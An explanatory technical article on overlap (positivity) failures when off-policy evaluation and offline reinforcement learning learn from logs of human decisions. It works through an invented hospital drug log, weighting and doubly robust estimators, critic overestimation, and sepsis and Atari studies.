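# Overlap failures when training AI policies on logs of human decisions

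## Learning a policy from records of human decisions

An overlap failure happens when developers train a decision-making system on records of human choices, and the system then recommends something that people in those records rarely or never chose in similar cases. Because the records show outcomes only for the choices people made, they contain few or no outcomes for the recommended choice, so any estimate of how well it would work comes from the assumed form of a statistical model. The problem arises in statistics when researchers use hospital data to estimate a treatment's effect, and in machine learning when they train systems to pick treatments, advertisements, films or lessons.

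Researchers train policies on records because the alternative is trial and error on people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student, and that a system that experiments on real ones can do harm, especially early on, when it knows little. Records of normal operations already exist, and collecting them doesn't require changing how decisions are made.

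### One hospital's log

Suppose a hospital treats an infection with one of two drugs, A and B. For each patient, the hospital records the condition on admission, the drug the doctor picked, and whether the patient recovered within 30 days. These are called the context $x$, the action $a$ and the outcome $y$, and a dataset of such cases is called a log. The behaviour policy $b(a \mid x)$ gives the probability that the doctors choose each drug for each kind of patient. Hospitals don't usually record these probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate them. An action's propensity is its probability under the behaviour policy in a given context, and the context's support is the set of actions with positive propensity.

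The learned policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the rule that a developer trains on the log. Its value is what the developer wants to know: the "average outcome in a world where the policy's recommendations are followed", in the words of *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026). Write $Y(a)$ for the outcome a patient would have under drug $a$, whether or not the patient got it. Then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}\big(Y(a) \mid x\big).$$

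Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform, using data gathered under a different policy. It is harder than checking an ordinary classifier because each case shows the outcome of only one action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) notes that logs in health care and web advertising contain the result of the chosen treatment or advertisement, but not the results of the alternatives. If the new policy disagrees with the doctor about a patient, that patient's record doesn't show the outcome of the treatment the new policy would have chosen.

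Here is a small invented log of 300 patients.

| Patients | Given A | Recovered on A | Given B | Recovered on B | Propensity of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild infection | 80 | 64 | 20 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Severe infection | 20 | 10 | 80 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Kidney failure | 100 | 40 | 0 | none to count | 0 |

Of the 100 patients who got B, 66 recovered, but the value of the policy "give everyone B" is not 0.66, because the doctors gave B mostly to severe cases and never to patients with kidney failure.

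### What lets a log identify a value

Three assumptions connect the log to $V(\pi)$. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a patient who got drug $a$ really is $Y(a)$. No confounding means that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Overlap means that every action the learned policy may take has positive propensity in that context; statisticians also call it positivity, and reinforcement-learning researchers call it coverage. With all three in hand the argument is short:

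$$\mathbb{E}\big(Y(a) \mid x\big) = \mathbb{E}\big(Y(a) \mid x, A = a\big) = \mathbb{E}\big(Y \mid x, A = a\big).$$

The first step uses the assumption of no confounding, which means that among patients with the same context, those who got $a$ are no different from the rest. The second uses consistency. The right-hand side is an average over logged patients, and overlap guarantees that there are patients to average over.

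The consistency assumption can fail in practice. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) imagines a prenatal programme that some hospitals adopt and others don't. If the adopting hospitals skipped parts of the protocol, their death rate is not the death rate under the programme as designed. Labrecque also lists a fourth assumption, that the records are accurate. In his example, the programme lowers neonatal deaths by 0.3 per 1,000 births, but if the records show the wrong programme for 20 of the 100 hospitals and miss a few of the deaths, the apparent benefit shrinks to 0.09 per 1,000.

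Of the three main assumptions, only overlap can be checked fairly directly against the log. An analyst can count the cases in each group, as in the table, or fit a model of the propensities when there are too many groups to count. Checking consistency requires knowing what people actually did when they recorded an action. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls unconfoundedness "fundamentally untestable". *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) gives a standard example, in which income affects both who takes a statin and who has a heart attack. If the log omits income, the estimate is wrong and nothing in the log reveals the error.

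Recording more about each patient helps guard against confounding, but it also makes overlap worse. The more the log records of what the doctor saw, the more predictable the doctor's choice becomes, and the closer the propensities get to 0 or 1. Both *A First Course in Causal Inference* and *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) note this tension, which has no general resolution.

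Even the overlap check has a limit. An empty cell can mean that doctors never give B to such patients, or that they sometimes do and the log happened to miss it. More data from the same hospital will eventually fill the second kind of gap. It can't fill the first, and two lines show why. The probability of seeing a given record factors into three parts:

$$P(x, a, y) = P(x)\; b(a \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, a),$$
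$$b(a \mid x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(x, a, y) = 0 \text{ for every } y, \text{ whatever } P(y \mid x, a) \text{ is.}$$

If doctors never give treatment B to patients with kidney failure, their log will be the same whether B would cure all those patients or kill them, however many records it holds. Human logs have many such gaps, because people follow rules and avoid what they expect to go badly. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which derives prescribing rules for hepatitis C in patients who also have HIV, acknowledges that its method cannot find contraindications that most physicians already follow strictly. The more consistently doctors avoid a dangerous prescription, the less evidence their log holds that it is dangerous.

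Overlap requires doctors to sometimes choose the treatments the learned policy would choose, not to try every treatment on every patient. This may be easy to satisfy for one fixed policy, but it becomes very hard during training, when the learner compares many candidate policies. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, observe that a typical neural-network policy puts some probability on every action, so a guarantee for the whole search would require positive propensity for every action in every context.

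### Three estimators

Three basic estimators turn a log of $n$ cases into an estimated value. Outcome regression, or the direct method, fits a model $\hat q(x, a)$ of the average outcome and uses its predictions for whatever the policy would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\, \hat q(x_i, a).$$

Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of outcomes. It keeps the logged outcomes and reweights them, so that actions the doctors underused count for more:

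$$\hat V_{\text{ipw}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat b(a_i \mid x_i)}\, y_i.$$

The fraction is the importance weight: the learned policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity. The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct its errors on logged cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{dr}} = \hat V_{\text{reg}} + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat b(a_i \mid x_i)} \big(y_i - \hat q(x_i, a_i)\big).$$

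With the kidney patients excluded, regression and weighting give the same estimate for "give everyone B" on the other 200. A regression that fits each group separately predicts 0.9 for mild cases and 0.6 for severe ones, which averages to 0.75. Weighting counts each mild patient on B five times and each severe patient on B 1.25 times, which gives (18 × 5 + 48 × 1.25) / 200 = 0.75.

Suppose the doubly robust estimator uses a bad outcome model that ignores severity and predicts 0.66 for everybody on B. The mild patients on B had 4.8 more recoveries in total than predicted, and the severe ones had 4.8 fewer. After weighting, the correction is (4.8 × 5 − 4.8 × 1.25) / 200, or 0.09, which brings the estimate back to 0.75. If the outcome model is good but the propensity is wrongly set to 0.5 for everyone, plain weighting gives 0.66. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.75, because the outcome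 model leaves no errors to weight. In general, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* proves in a few lines, the bias is an average of the product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model's error is zero everywhere.

All of this relied on overlap. If we put the kidney patients back, the true value of "give everyone B" is (0.9 + 0.6 + $q$) / 3, where $q$ is the recovery rate of kidney patients on B. The log is consistent with any $q$ from 0 to 1, so the value lies between 0.50 and 0.83.

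Regression returns a single estimate rather than a range. Fitting each group separately would at least leave a blank where there is no data, but analysts with many variables use models that impose some structure. A common choice is a baseline for each group plus a constant effect of the drug. In this log, B adds 0.1 in both groups that received it, so the additive model fits every filled cell exactly. It predicts 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for kidney patients on B and estimates the policy's value at 0.67. The 0.5 is extrapolated from the model's form rather than based on similar logged cases, but the output doesn't distinguish it from the 0.9 and the 0.6. Labrecque's example has the same problem. Only large specialist hospitals adopted the programme, and it had no effect there, but a regression on all hospitals returns an effect of zero for the others too.

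Weighting fails differently. No kidney patient got B, so there is no outcome to weight up, and the estimate is 150 / 300 = 0.50, the same as if none of them had recovered. Sachdeva and colleagues prove in general that the bias equals minus the expected outcome on the unsupported actions, and that more data doesn't reduce it. Whether the estimate is too low or too high depends on how outcomes are scored. If a failure is scored as −1 and a recovery as 0, the same calculation gives −0.17, which corresponds to a recovery rate of 0.83, as if every kidney patient had recovered. A common repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which makes the scoring irrelevant. Here it gives 0.75, which is the correct value of B for patients with mild or severe infection but leaves out the kidney patients.

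The doubly robust estimate is 0.67. The estimator uses logged cases to correct the regression's predictions, but there are no logged cases in the gap, so the predictions there stay uncorrected.

When overlap is weak, meaning the propensity is positive but tiny, the doubly robust estimator also inherits the high variance of weighting. Suppose one of the hundred kidney patients had received B. That patient's weight would be 100, and the weighting estimate would be 0.83 if the patient recovered and 0.50 if not. The doubly robust estimate would take the same two values if the regression's prediction were held fixed at 0.5. One person's recovery would therefore change the estimated value of a hospital-wide policy by 0.33, even though overlap formally holds and the estimator is formally unbiased.

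### Decisions in sequence

Many decisions come in series, as when a doctor adjusts a dose daily or a tutor picks one exercise after another. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for such a series from a fixed log, with no new trials. The context becomes a state $s$, which includes the effects of earlier actions. Each step yields a reward $r$ and leads to a next state $s'$. The value of a policy is then the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) that reduces the weight of later rewards.

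For a sequence of decisions, the importance weight is the product of one ratio per step, so it can become very large even when overlap at each step is good. If doctors flip a coin between drugs A and B every day for 20 days, overlap at each step could hardly be better. But a policy of always giving B matches only one patient in $2^{20}$, or about a million, and that patient carries a weight of about a million. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to explain why the number of logged episodes that weighting needs can grow exponentially with their length. In practice, according to *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025), overlap problems in such data show up as nearly deterministic treatment rules or very rare treatment paths.

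The usual way round is a critic, also known as a Q-function. It is a model $Q(s, a)$ of the long-run outcome of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the learned policy afterwards. The critic plays the part that $\hat q$ played above, except that the log contains no column of long-run outcomes under the new policy to fit it to. Developers construct one. The true critic satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the long-run outcome equals the immediate reward plus the discounted long-run outcome from the next state. So they fit $Q(s, a)$ by regression to the Bellman target

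$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a'),$$

recompute the targets with the new critic, and repeat. To search for the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, they replace the sum with $\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.

The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but $a'$ comes from the learned policy. Suppose a patient with a severe infection gets drug A on Monday, with no reward yet, and has kidney failure by Tuesday. If the learned policy would now give drug B, the target for Monday's decision is the critic's guess about B in kidney failure, perhaps the additive model's 0.5. Doctors gave A to severe patients often enough that counting cases would reveal no problem with Monday's decision, even though the value the critic learns for it depends on a guess about Tuesday, where the log has a gap.

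Using a critic relaxes the overlap requirement, because the log must cover only the state–action pairs that the learned policy visits, not its complete sequences. For one standard method, Jiang and Xie bound the error by a quantity that grows with the square root of the worst ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the log contains it. That ratio is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the log lacks. If the critic is linear in known features, the bound can still be finite, but only under the assumption that the linear form holds where there are no data, which is the same kind of assumption that the additive model relies on. Even with good coverage, unlimited data and a model class that contains the exact answer, the repeated regression can diverge, because each round's targets depend on the previous round's fit.

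### Copying people or improving on them

A developer with a log of human decisions can train a system to do what the people did, without estimating values. This method, called imitation learning or behavioural cloning, chooses the policy under which the logged actions are most probable and ignores the recorded outcomes. Weisenthal objects that the resulting policy can only be as good as the people it imitates. If a medical community prescribes statins by looking at cholesterol alone, a system that imitates it will do the same, regardless of how the patients' hearts fared.

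Value-based learning uses the outcomes. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes the two basic methods. One fits an outcome model and picks the action with the highest prediction in each context, and the other adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the weighted estimate of its value. Weisenthal discusses a mixed objective that subtracts from the estimated value a penalty for distance from the clinicians' policy, and finds it hard to say how large the penalty should be.

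An exact copy of the behaviour policy always has overlap, since it takes only actions that people took. In the hospital log, its value is the overall recovery rate, 180 of 300, or 0.60. That figure also depends on the no-confounding assumption, because a copy that uses only the recorded context can't act on what the doctors noticed but didn't write down. A policy that gives B to mild and severe cases and keeps kidney patients on A has an estimated value of 0.63, and every part of that estimate is based on logged patients. A learner that relies on the additive model also gives B to the kidney patients, for an estimated value of 0.67. The higher estimate implies ten more recoveries among the 300 patients, the same gain as the previous policy makes over the doctors' 180, but no kidney patient in the log got B.

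## Why such records leave actions untested

### Gaps by rule and gaps by chance

If the hospital forbids drug B for patients with kidney failure, its log will have no records of such patients receiving it. Statisticians call this a deterministic violation of positivity. If doctors occasionally give B to these patients but the log happens to contain no examples, the violation is stochastic.

*A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) lists contraindications and legal bans as typical sources of gaps created by rules. Clinical guidelines are another. According to *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, current stroke guidelines rule out clot-dissolving treatment for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, point out that hospitals sometimes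 give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the propensity for that treatment isn't exactly zero, but they still count this as a structural gap. Those few accidental cases would also be a poor guide to what happens when the drug is given deliberately.

Gaps that arise by chance can be just as hard to overcome in practice. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* examines what would happen if all New Zealanders who don't attend religious services began to. Non-attenders are free to start, but only 2–3% begin attending monthly in any given year. Even with six waves of survey data and 62 background variables, the paper concludes that the question can't be answered without substantial extrapolation. The data did support estimating the effect of everyone stopping.

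An empty cell looks the same whether the missing choice was impossible or only rare. In a worked example by Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group took the action under study. If each person had a 1% chance of not taking it, all 15 would still take it 86% of the time, so the data fit that explanation about as well as one in which everyone had to take it. The hospital's sample of 100 kidney patients, none of whom got B, rules out more possibilities. But even if doctors gave B to 3% of such patients, about one in 20 samples of that size would include no one who got it.

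More records fill gaps that arose by chance only if the contexts are coarse. If the context includes exact age or blood pressure, hardly any two patients share one, so a log of any size will lack exact matches for most new patients. Analysts then fit a model that draws on similar patients, for example by estimating how doctors treat 55-year-olds from how they treat people aged 54 and 56. This is reasonable when the gap arose by chance and the model's form is about right. The model also produces an estimate when a rule caused the gap, but no future record made under that rule can correct that estimate.

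### Deterministic logging and new actions

In the examples so far, doctors varied their choices for at least some patients. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025) single out two harder cases in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*. The first is deterministic logging, where the people or software that made the log always took the same action in a given context. The second is a new action, such as a drug that reached the market after the log ended, which has a propensity of zero in every context.

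Deterministic logging is common where decisions follow a threshold. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a study of HIV patients in which treatment depended on whether a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, was below 200 per microlitre. Everyone with the same count got the same treatment, so no hidden factor could have influenced the choice, and the assumption of no confounding holds automatically. But overlap fails for every patient. Researchers can still compare patients just below 200 with patients just above, a method called regression discontinuity. If outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with the count, the jump at 200 is the effect of treatment for patients at the threshold, but it is not evidence about the effect for patients with a count of 500.

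A new action has no threshold to exploit. Natsubori and colleagues suggest borrowing logs from other places, such as hospitals that already use a new drug. Their method splits the average outcome into a part that similar hospitals share, which it estimates by weighting their pooled logs, and a part specific to each hospital, which it estimates by regression. At least one of the similar hospitals must sometimes take the action. The estimate is unbiased if the regression also gets the differences between hospitals right, but the researchers don't expect it to do so exactly. This is a real concern for a new drug because the hospital that wants to adopt it has no outcomes with the drug to show how its patients' results would differ from those elsewhere.

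They tested the method on data from a video app, with ten simulated groups of users and 30 videos. As they raised the share of videos that were new to the target group from 0 to 80%, methods that used only that group's log became more biased, while theirs stayed about as accurate. The test somewhat favored borrowing from other groups' logs, because all ten groups came from the same 1,411 users and their taste in videos didn't depend on the group. A drug may work differently in two hospitals with different nursing or equipment. Borrowing also can't help test alternatives to a rule that every hospital follows.

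### Why recording more makes overlap worse

Recording more variables guards against confounding but makes overlap harder to achieve. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) quantifies how demanding overlap becomes as the number of recorded variables, or covariates, grows. The paper studies strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. Many modern estimators need this stronger condition for their usual guarantees, because their variance grows without limit as propensities approach zero.

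Suppose half the patients get drug A and half get drug B, and the hospital records a set of yes-or-no traits. Each trait is present in 60% of the patients on B and 40% of those on A, and within each group the traits are independent. A patient with a given trait gets B with probability 0.6, so one trait predicts the drug only weakly. But with 100 traits, a typical patient on B has 60 of them. Each trait present multiplies the odds of B by 1.5 and each one absent divides them by 1.5, so the odds for this patient are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, and hardly any patients with a record like this get A.

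The theorem runs in the other direction. If strict overlap holds, then the two groups of patients must look alike on average. When half the patients get each drug and the hospital records $p$ covariates,

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mathbb{E}(x_k \mid B)-\mathbb{E}(x_k \mid A)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}.$$

The left side is the average gap between the groups' means. $\lambda$ measures how strongly the covariates move together. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix within a group, using the group where that eigenvalue is smaller. If the split between the drugs is unequal, the constant in the large brackets changes, but it still doesn't depend on $p$.

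For the 100 independent traits, $\lambda$ is 0.24. The actual gap is 0.20, which exceeds the bound of 0.13 for $\eta = 0.1$, so some patients must have propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. With 1,000 such traits, the bound would fall to 0.04. The bound applies to the whole population of patients, so a longer log doesn't raise it.

The bound tightens like this only when the covariates aren't too correlated. If 100 lab values all mostly reflect how sick the patient is, $\lambda$ grows along with $p$ and the bound doesn't tighten. The theorem also doesn't show that any propensity reaches zero. Ordinary overlap can hold while strict overlap fails, and the log then has weak overlap and very large weights.

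D'Amour and colleagues also show that if every propensity lies between 0.1 and 0.9, no model can predict the doctors' choices correctly more than 90% of the time. Developers can check this more easily. One who predicts 97% of the choices correctly on new cases should assume that many propensities are tiny.

Including fewer of the recorded variables in the context can partly solve this problem. If doctors base their choice on only a few of them, overlap has to hold only for those few. Some variables, perhaps including which doctor was on duty, affect the choice but don't otherwise affect the outcome. Leaving these out improves overlap without adding confounding. But someone has to know which variables can be left out, and omitting the wrong one brings back the confounding that the extra records were supposed to remove.

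### More actions and more steps

Real decisions usually involve more than two choices. In research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developers commonly sort the doses of two treatments (intravenous fluids, and drugs that raise blood pressure) into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions. Three treatments with five levels each would make 125, and five would make 3,125. A log of 10,000 decisions would then have an average of about three per action, and fewer still for each type of patient. Written replies are an extreme case, because almost none of the possible replies appear in the log.

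People don't spread their choices evenly across actions either. Sachdeva and colleagues note that full support is least realistic when there are many actions and most of them work badly, because nobody has reason to keep trying the bad ones. ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from intensive-care records, has 713 patient states and 25 actions, or 17,825 state-action pairs. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, report that only 2,238 of these pairs appear more than 20 times in the underlying records, about three actions per state.

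Under the benchmark's estimate of the doctors' own policy, 48% of episodes include at least one action that the log contains 20 times or fewer for that state. A system that copied this policy exactly would have overlap by definition, but it would take such rarely logged actions just as often.

Long sequences thin out the log even when the learned policy mostly agrees with the doctors. Suppose it agrees 90% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. With a decision every four hours, a little over two days of care takes 13 steps. The share of records that match the policy throughout is then

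$$0.9^{13} \approx 0.25, \qquad \text{and at 70\% agreement,} \qquad 0.7^{13} \approx 0.01.$$

Out of 10,000 patients, about 2,500 would match in the first case and only about 100 in the second.

In practice, agreement probably isn't independent from step to step. If the policy always agreed with the doctors on half of the patients and agreed at 80% of steps on the rest, average agreement would still be 90%, but about 53% of records would match. Nearly all of the matching records would come from the first half, so the log would contain little evidence about the patients for whom the new policy makes a difference.

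Researchers measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted log. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) cites a sepsis policy for which 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of a few dozen. Adding patients helps only if doctors treated some of them the way the policy would. Smit and colleagues also reviewed 79 intensive-care studies of treatments that change over time, and 54 never mentioned positivity.

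### Choosing the length of a step

A hospital record is a stream of events, so the number of steps depends partly on how the developer cuts it into intervals. Most sepsis studies use four-hour intervals, following an influential 2018 paper. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared intervals of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. Each record covered up to 80 hours, giving up to 80 decisions with one-hour intervals and up to 10 with eight-hour intervals.

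Finer time steps gave the policies more chances to diverge from the doctors. On validation data cut into eight-hour steps, the effective sample size of the candidate policies went above 350. With one-hour steps it reached only about 80, out of some 2,750 stays. Even these figures are somewhat high, because Sun and Tang capped the largest weights and mixed a little of the doctors' behaviour into each policy before evaluating it.

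The policies that Sun and Tang learned with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, at least when they used a fixed nearest-neighbour model of the doctors' behaviour, so longer steps are not necessarily safer. To make the comparison fair, they also tested each policy on data cut at the other intervals. On one-hour data, the policies learned at one and two hours scored higher than the one learned at eight, with similar effective sample sizes, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On four-hour data, the differences nearly vanished.

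Longer time steps make overlap look better partly by grouping different treatments together. If one patient gets all their fluid in the first hour and another gets the same amount spread over eight, an eight-hour step records the same action for both. This leaves fewer empty cells, but it makes the consistency assumption harder to defend because one recorded action can now refer to different treatments.

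### When the propensities are estimates

Since hospitals rarely record propensities, developers have to use a fitted model of the doctors' behaviour to look for gaps. But many such models, including logistic regression and neural networks with the usual output layer, never output a probability of zero.

In the example from Zivich and colleagues, 246 people are divided into four groups, and all 15 people in one group took the action. A logistic regression that adds the effects of the two background variables estimates about a 6% chance of not taking the action in that group. This estimate comes from the other three groups and the assumption that the effects add up. A developer who accepted any option with an estimated propensity above 5% would accept not taking the action for this group, even though everyone in it took the action.

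More flexible models don't reliably fix this. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the same data. When they required at least ten people in each final branch, the forest gave about the same answer as the logistic regression. With a minimum of five, it could return zero. Whether the gap showed up depended on this minimum, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

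Errors in the propensities also distort the importance weights. If a model estimates a propensity at 0.55 when it is really 0.50, that step's weight is about 9% too small. The same error at 13 steps in a row makes the cumulative weight about 3.5 times too small. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that in a simple navigation task with 15 steps, an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

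Raghu and colleagues then found that, on sepsis records, the neural network's errors were about twice as large for the sickest patients as for the least sick, because there were fewer very sick patients to learn from. A nearest-neighbour model, which looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients, had smaller errors at every level of severity. That comparison was somewhat circular, because the reference probabilities also came from nearest neighbours, in a held-out set. But the nearest-neighbour model also did better in a fairer test, in which the researchers estimated the average outcome of one group of patients from the records of another and compared it with the true figure. With weighting alone, its squared error was roughly half the neural network's. With a doubly robust estimator, the two models' errors were about equal, because the result depended mostly on the outcome model.

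Counting is cruder, but it doesn't fill empty cells. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) concerns children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Its method groups similar patient states into clusters, counts how often clinicians chose each action in each cluster, and treats an action as supported only if its count is high enough. The result depends on how broad the clusters are. If a cluster combined the hospital's severe infection patients with its kidney patients, it would contain 80 uses of B among 200 people, and B would look well supported for all of them.

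## How a learner comes to prefer rarely taken actions

Gaps in a log do little harm unless the learned policy takes actions that people rarely took. A learner that searches for the policy with the highest estimated value tends to choose those actions, because its estimates are least reliable for them and the highest of many unreliable estimates is usually too high.

### Selecting the luckiest action

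Suppose a log contains 1,000 cases with the same context. Doctors took action A in 800 of them, and 60% of those patients recovered. The doctors took each of 20 other actions in 10 cases. All 20 have a true recovery rate of 50%, so A is the best choice.

The record of each rare action is like ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance that a particular one shows seven or more recoveries is

$$\frac{120+45+10+1}{2^{10}} = \frac{176}{1024} \approx 0.17,$$

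and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is $1 - (1 - 176/1024)^{20} \approx 0.98$. A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded rate will therefore almost always replace A with something worse. On average, the best-looking rare action shows about 7.9 recoveries out of 10. The developer would expect a recovery rate of 79% and get 50%, ten points below the doctors' usual choice.

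Each of the 20 estimates is correct on average. The bias comes from taking the maximum. If $\hat q(a)$ is an unbiased estimate of the true rate $q(a)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\max_a \hat q(a)\big) \;\ge\; \max_a q(a),$$

and the difference grows with the noise and, usually, with the number of actions. With only one rare action in the log, the learner would make this mistake about 17% of the time. With 20 rare actions but 100 cases of each, at least one would show a rate above 60% about 30% of the time. A itself can't get far ahead by luck, because 800 cases pin its rate down to within a few points.

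Switching estimators doesn't help. Each rare action has a propensity of 0.01, so inverse propensity weighting gives each of its cases a weight of 100. Eight recoveries then give 8 × 100 / 1,000 = 0.80, the same as the recorded rate. The doubly robust estimator also gives 0.80 if its outcome model uses the recorded rates.

For actions that nobody took, the error comes from the model's form instead of luck, but selection works in the same way. Overestimates change which treatment patients get, while underestimates mostly leave it unchanged. In the hospital log, the learner gave kidney patients drug B because the additive model predicted a 50% recovery rate, against 40% on A. If the model had predicted 30%, the learner would have kept them on A, possibly missing a better treatment but not giving anyone an untested one.

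### How a critic passes the error back

In a sequence of decisions, overestimating one action's value also inflates the estimates for the well-documented actions that lead to it, because the Bellman target for those earlier actions uses the critic's own estimates (bootstrapping). When the target takes the maximum over the next actions, it tends to select one whose value is overestimated.

Suppose treatment lasts three days. Action A keeps a patient stable with probability 0.9 on each of the first two days and leads to recovery with probability 0.6 on the third. There are again 20 rare actions, each with corresponding probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Patients who become unstable don't recover. The reward is 1 for recovery, with no discounting.

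For each day, the log holds 800 decisions for A, which match its true rates, and 10 for each rare action. On day 3, the luckiest rare action shows 8 recoveries out of 10. On days 1 and 2, the luckiest one kept all ten patients stable, which happens for at least one of 20 such actions about 90% of the time. The critic works backwards from day 3:

| Day | Critic's value for A | Critic's value for the luckiest rare action | True value of using A from then on | True value of the learned policy from then on |
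|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 1.0 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 1.0 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.49 | 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 |

The learned policy picks a rare action every day. The critic predicts that 80% of patients will recover, but 32% do, and 49% would have recovered if doctors had used A throughout. The overestimate grows from 30 percentage points on day 3 to 48 on day 1. The critic is also wrong about A on day 1, despite 800 cases, because its estimate for day 2 depends on a few lucky records.

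Extrapolation can cause the same trouble in a log with no noise. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes a problem with two states and two actions, in which only the second action in the first state earns a reward. The best policy takes that action, which leads to the second state, and then takes the first action to return. The log contains each of these two steps once, so it records perfect behaviour.

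The method used here values an action by averaging over logged cases of the same action, with more weight on cases from similar states. Since the log has only one case of each action, the method gives an action the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value is about 5.3 for the rewarded action and 4.7 for the other. Both values are correct for the logged steps, but the resulting policy takes the rewarded action everywhere, including in the state where it earns nothing.

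A learner that can run new trials corrects overestimates by acting on them. In the 1,000-case example, suppose it starts giving patients the rare action with 8 recoveries out of 10. After about 20 more patients, the record would on average be 18 out of 30, level with A, and further cases would push it lower. The learner would then try the next action with a lucky record and eventually return to A, although some patients would have received worse treatments in the meantime. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help in this setting, because it leads the learner to gather data where it knows little. In a fixed log, the record stays at 8 out of 10 however long the developer trains on it.

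### Learners that did worse than their source of data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with DDPG, then a standard algorithm, which trains a critic and adjusts a policy towards the actions that the critic rates highly. The main task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. They trained learners on three kinds of data, each with a million time steps:

- everything another agent had done during its own training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety;
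- data that two agents shared as they trained side by side, although only one of them controlled the robot;
- the actions of an already trained expert.

The learner that couldn't act did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three designs. The second design gives the strongest evidence because both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same records, yet the gap was large in every trial. With the expert's data, the learner soon began choosing actions that the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates diverged. On two much smaller tasks, DDPG learned well from just 5,000 steps of random actions, enough to cover the possibilities. The paper also introduced BCQ, an algorithm that restricts the learner to actions resembling those in the log.

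In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues found a similar problem in nine Atari video games, which have only a few possible actions. The data were 10 million steps from one partly trained agent. Three standard algorithms did poorly, and even the best of them generally scored below the agent that had produced the data, although some of that agent's moves were random. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier got much better results with such algorithms, but their log was larger and covered an agent's whole training history, so it contained the choices of many policies.

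In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney repeated the shared-data experiment on 57 Atari games and looked for the cause. The passive agent, which learned without acting, generally did worse again. On average, it preferred a different action from the active agent in more than 75% of states. In about 12 games, it also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

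One test isolated the role of bootstrapping by giving the passive agent the same targets as the active one. Its overestimation relative to the active agent disappeared, but its performance improved only a little. In another test, a copy of a trained agent continued training on data from the original, which was frozen. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It still collapsed when the copy was fitted to the returns actually obtained, with no bootstrapping.

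They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. This fits the 1,000-case example, which has no sequence of decisions and therefore no bootstrapping. A critic can be accurate for the actions in the log and wrong about the rest, and a policy that maximises over all actions will favour those whose value the critic overestimates.

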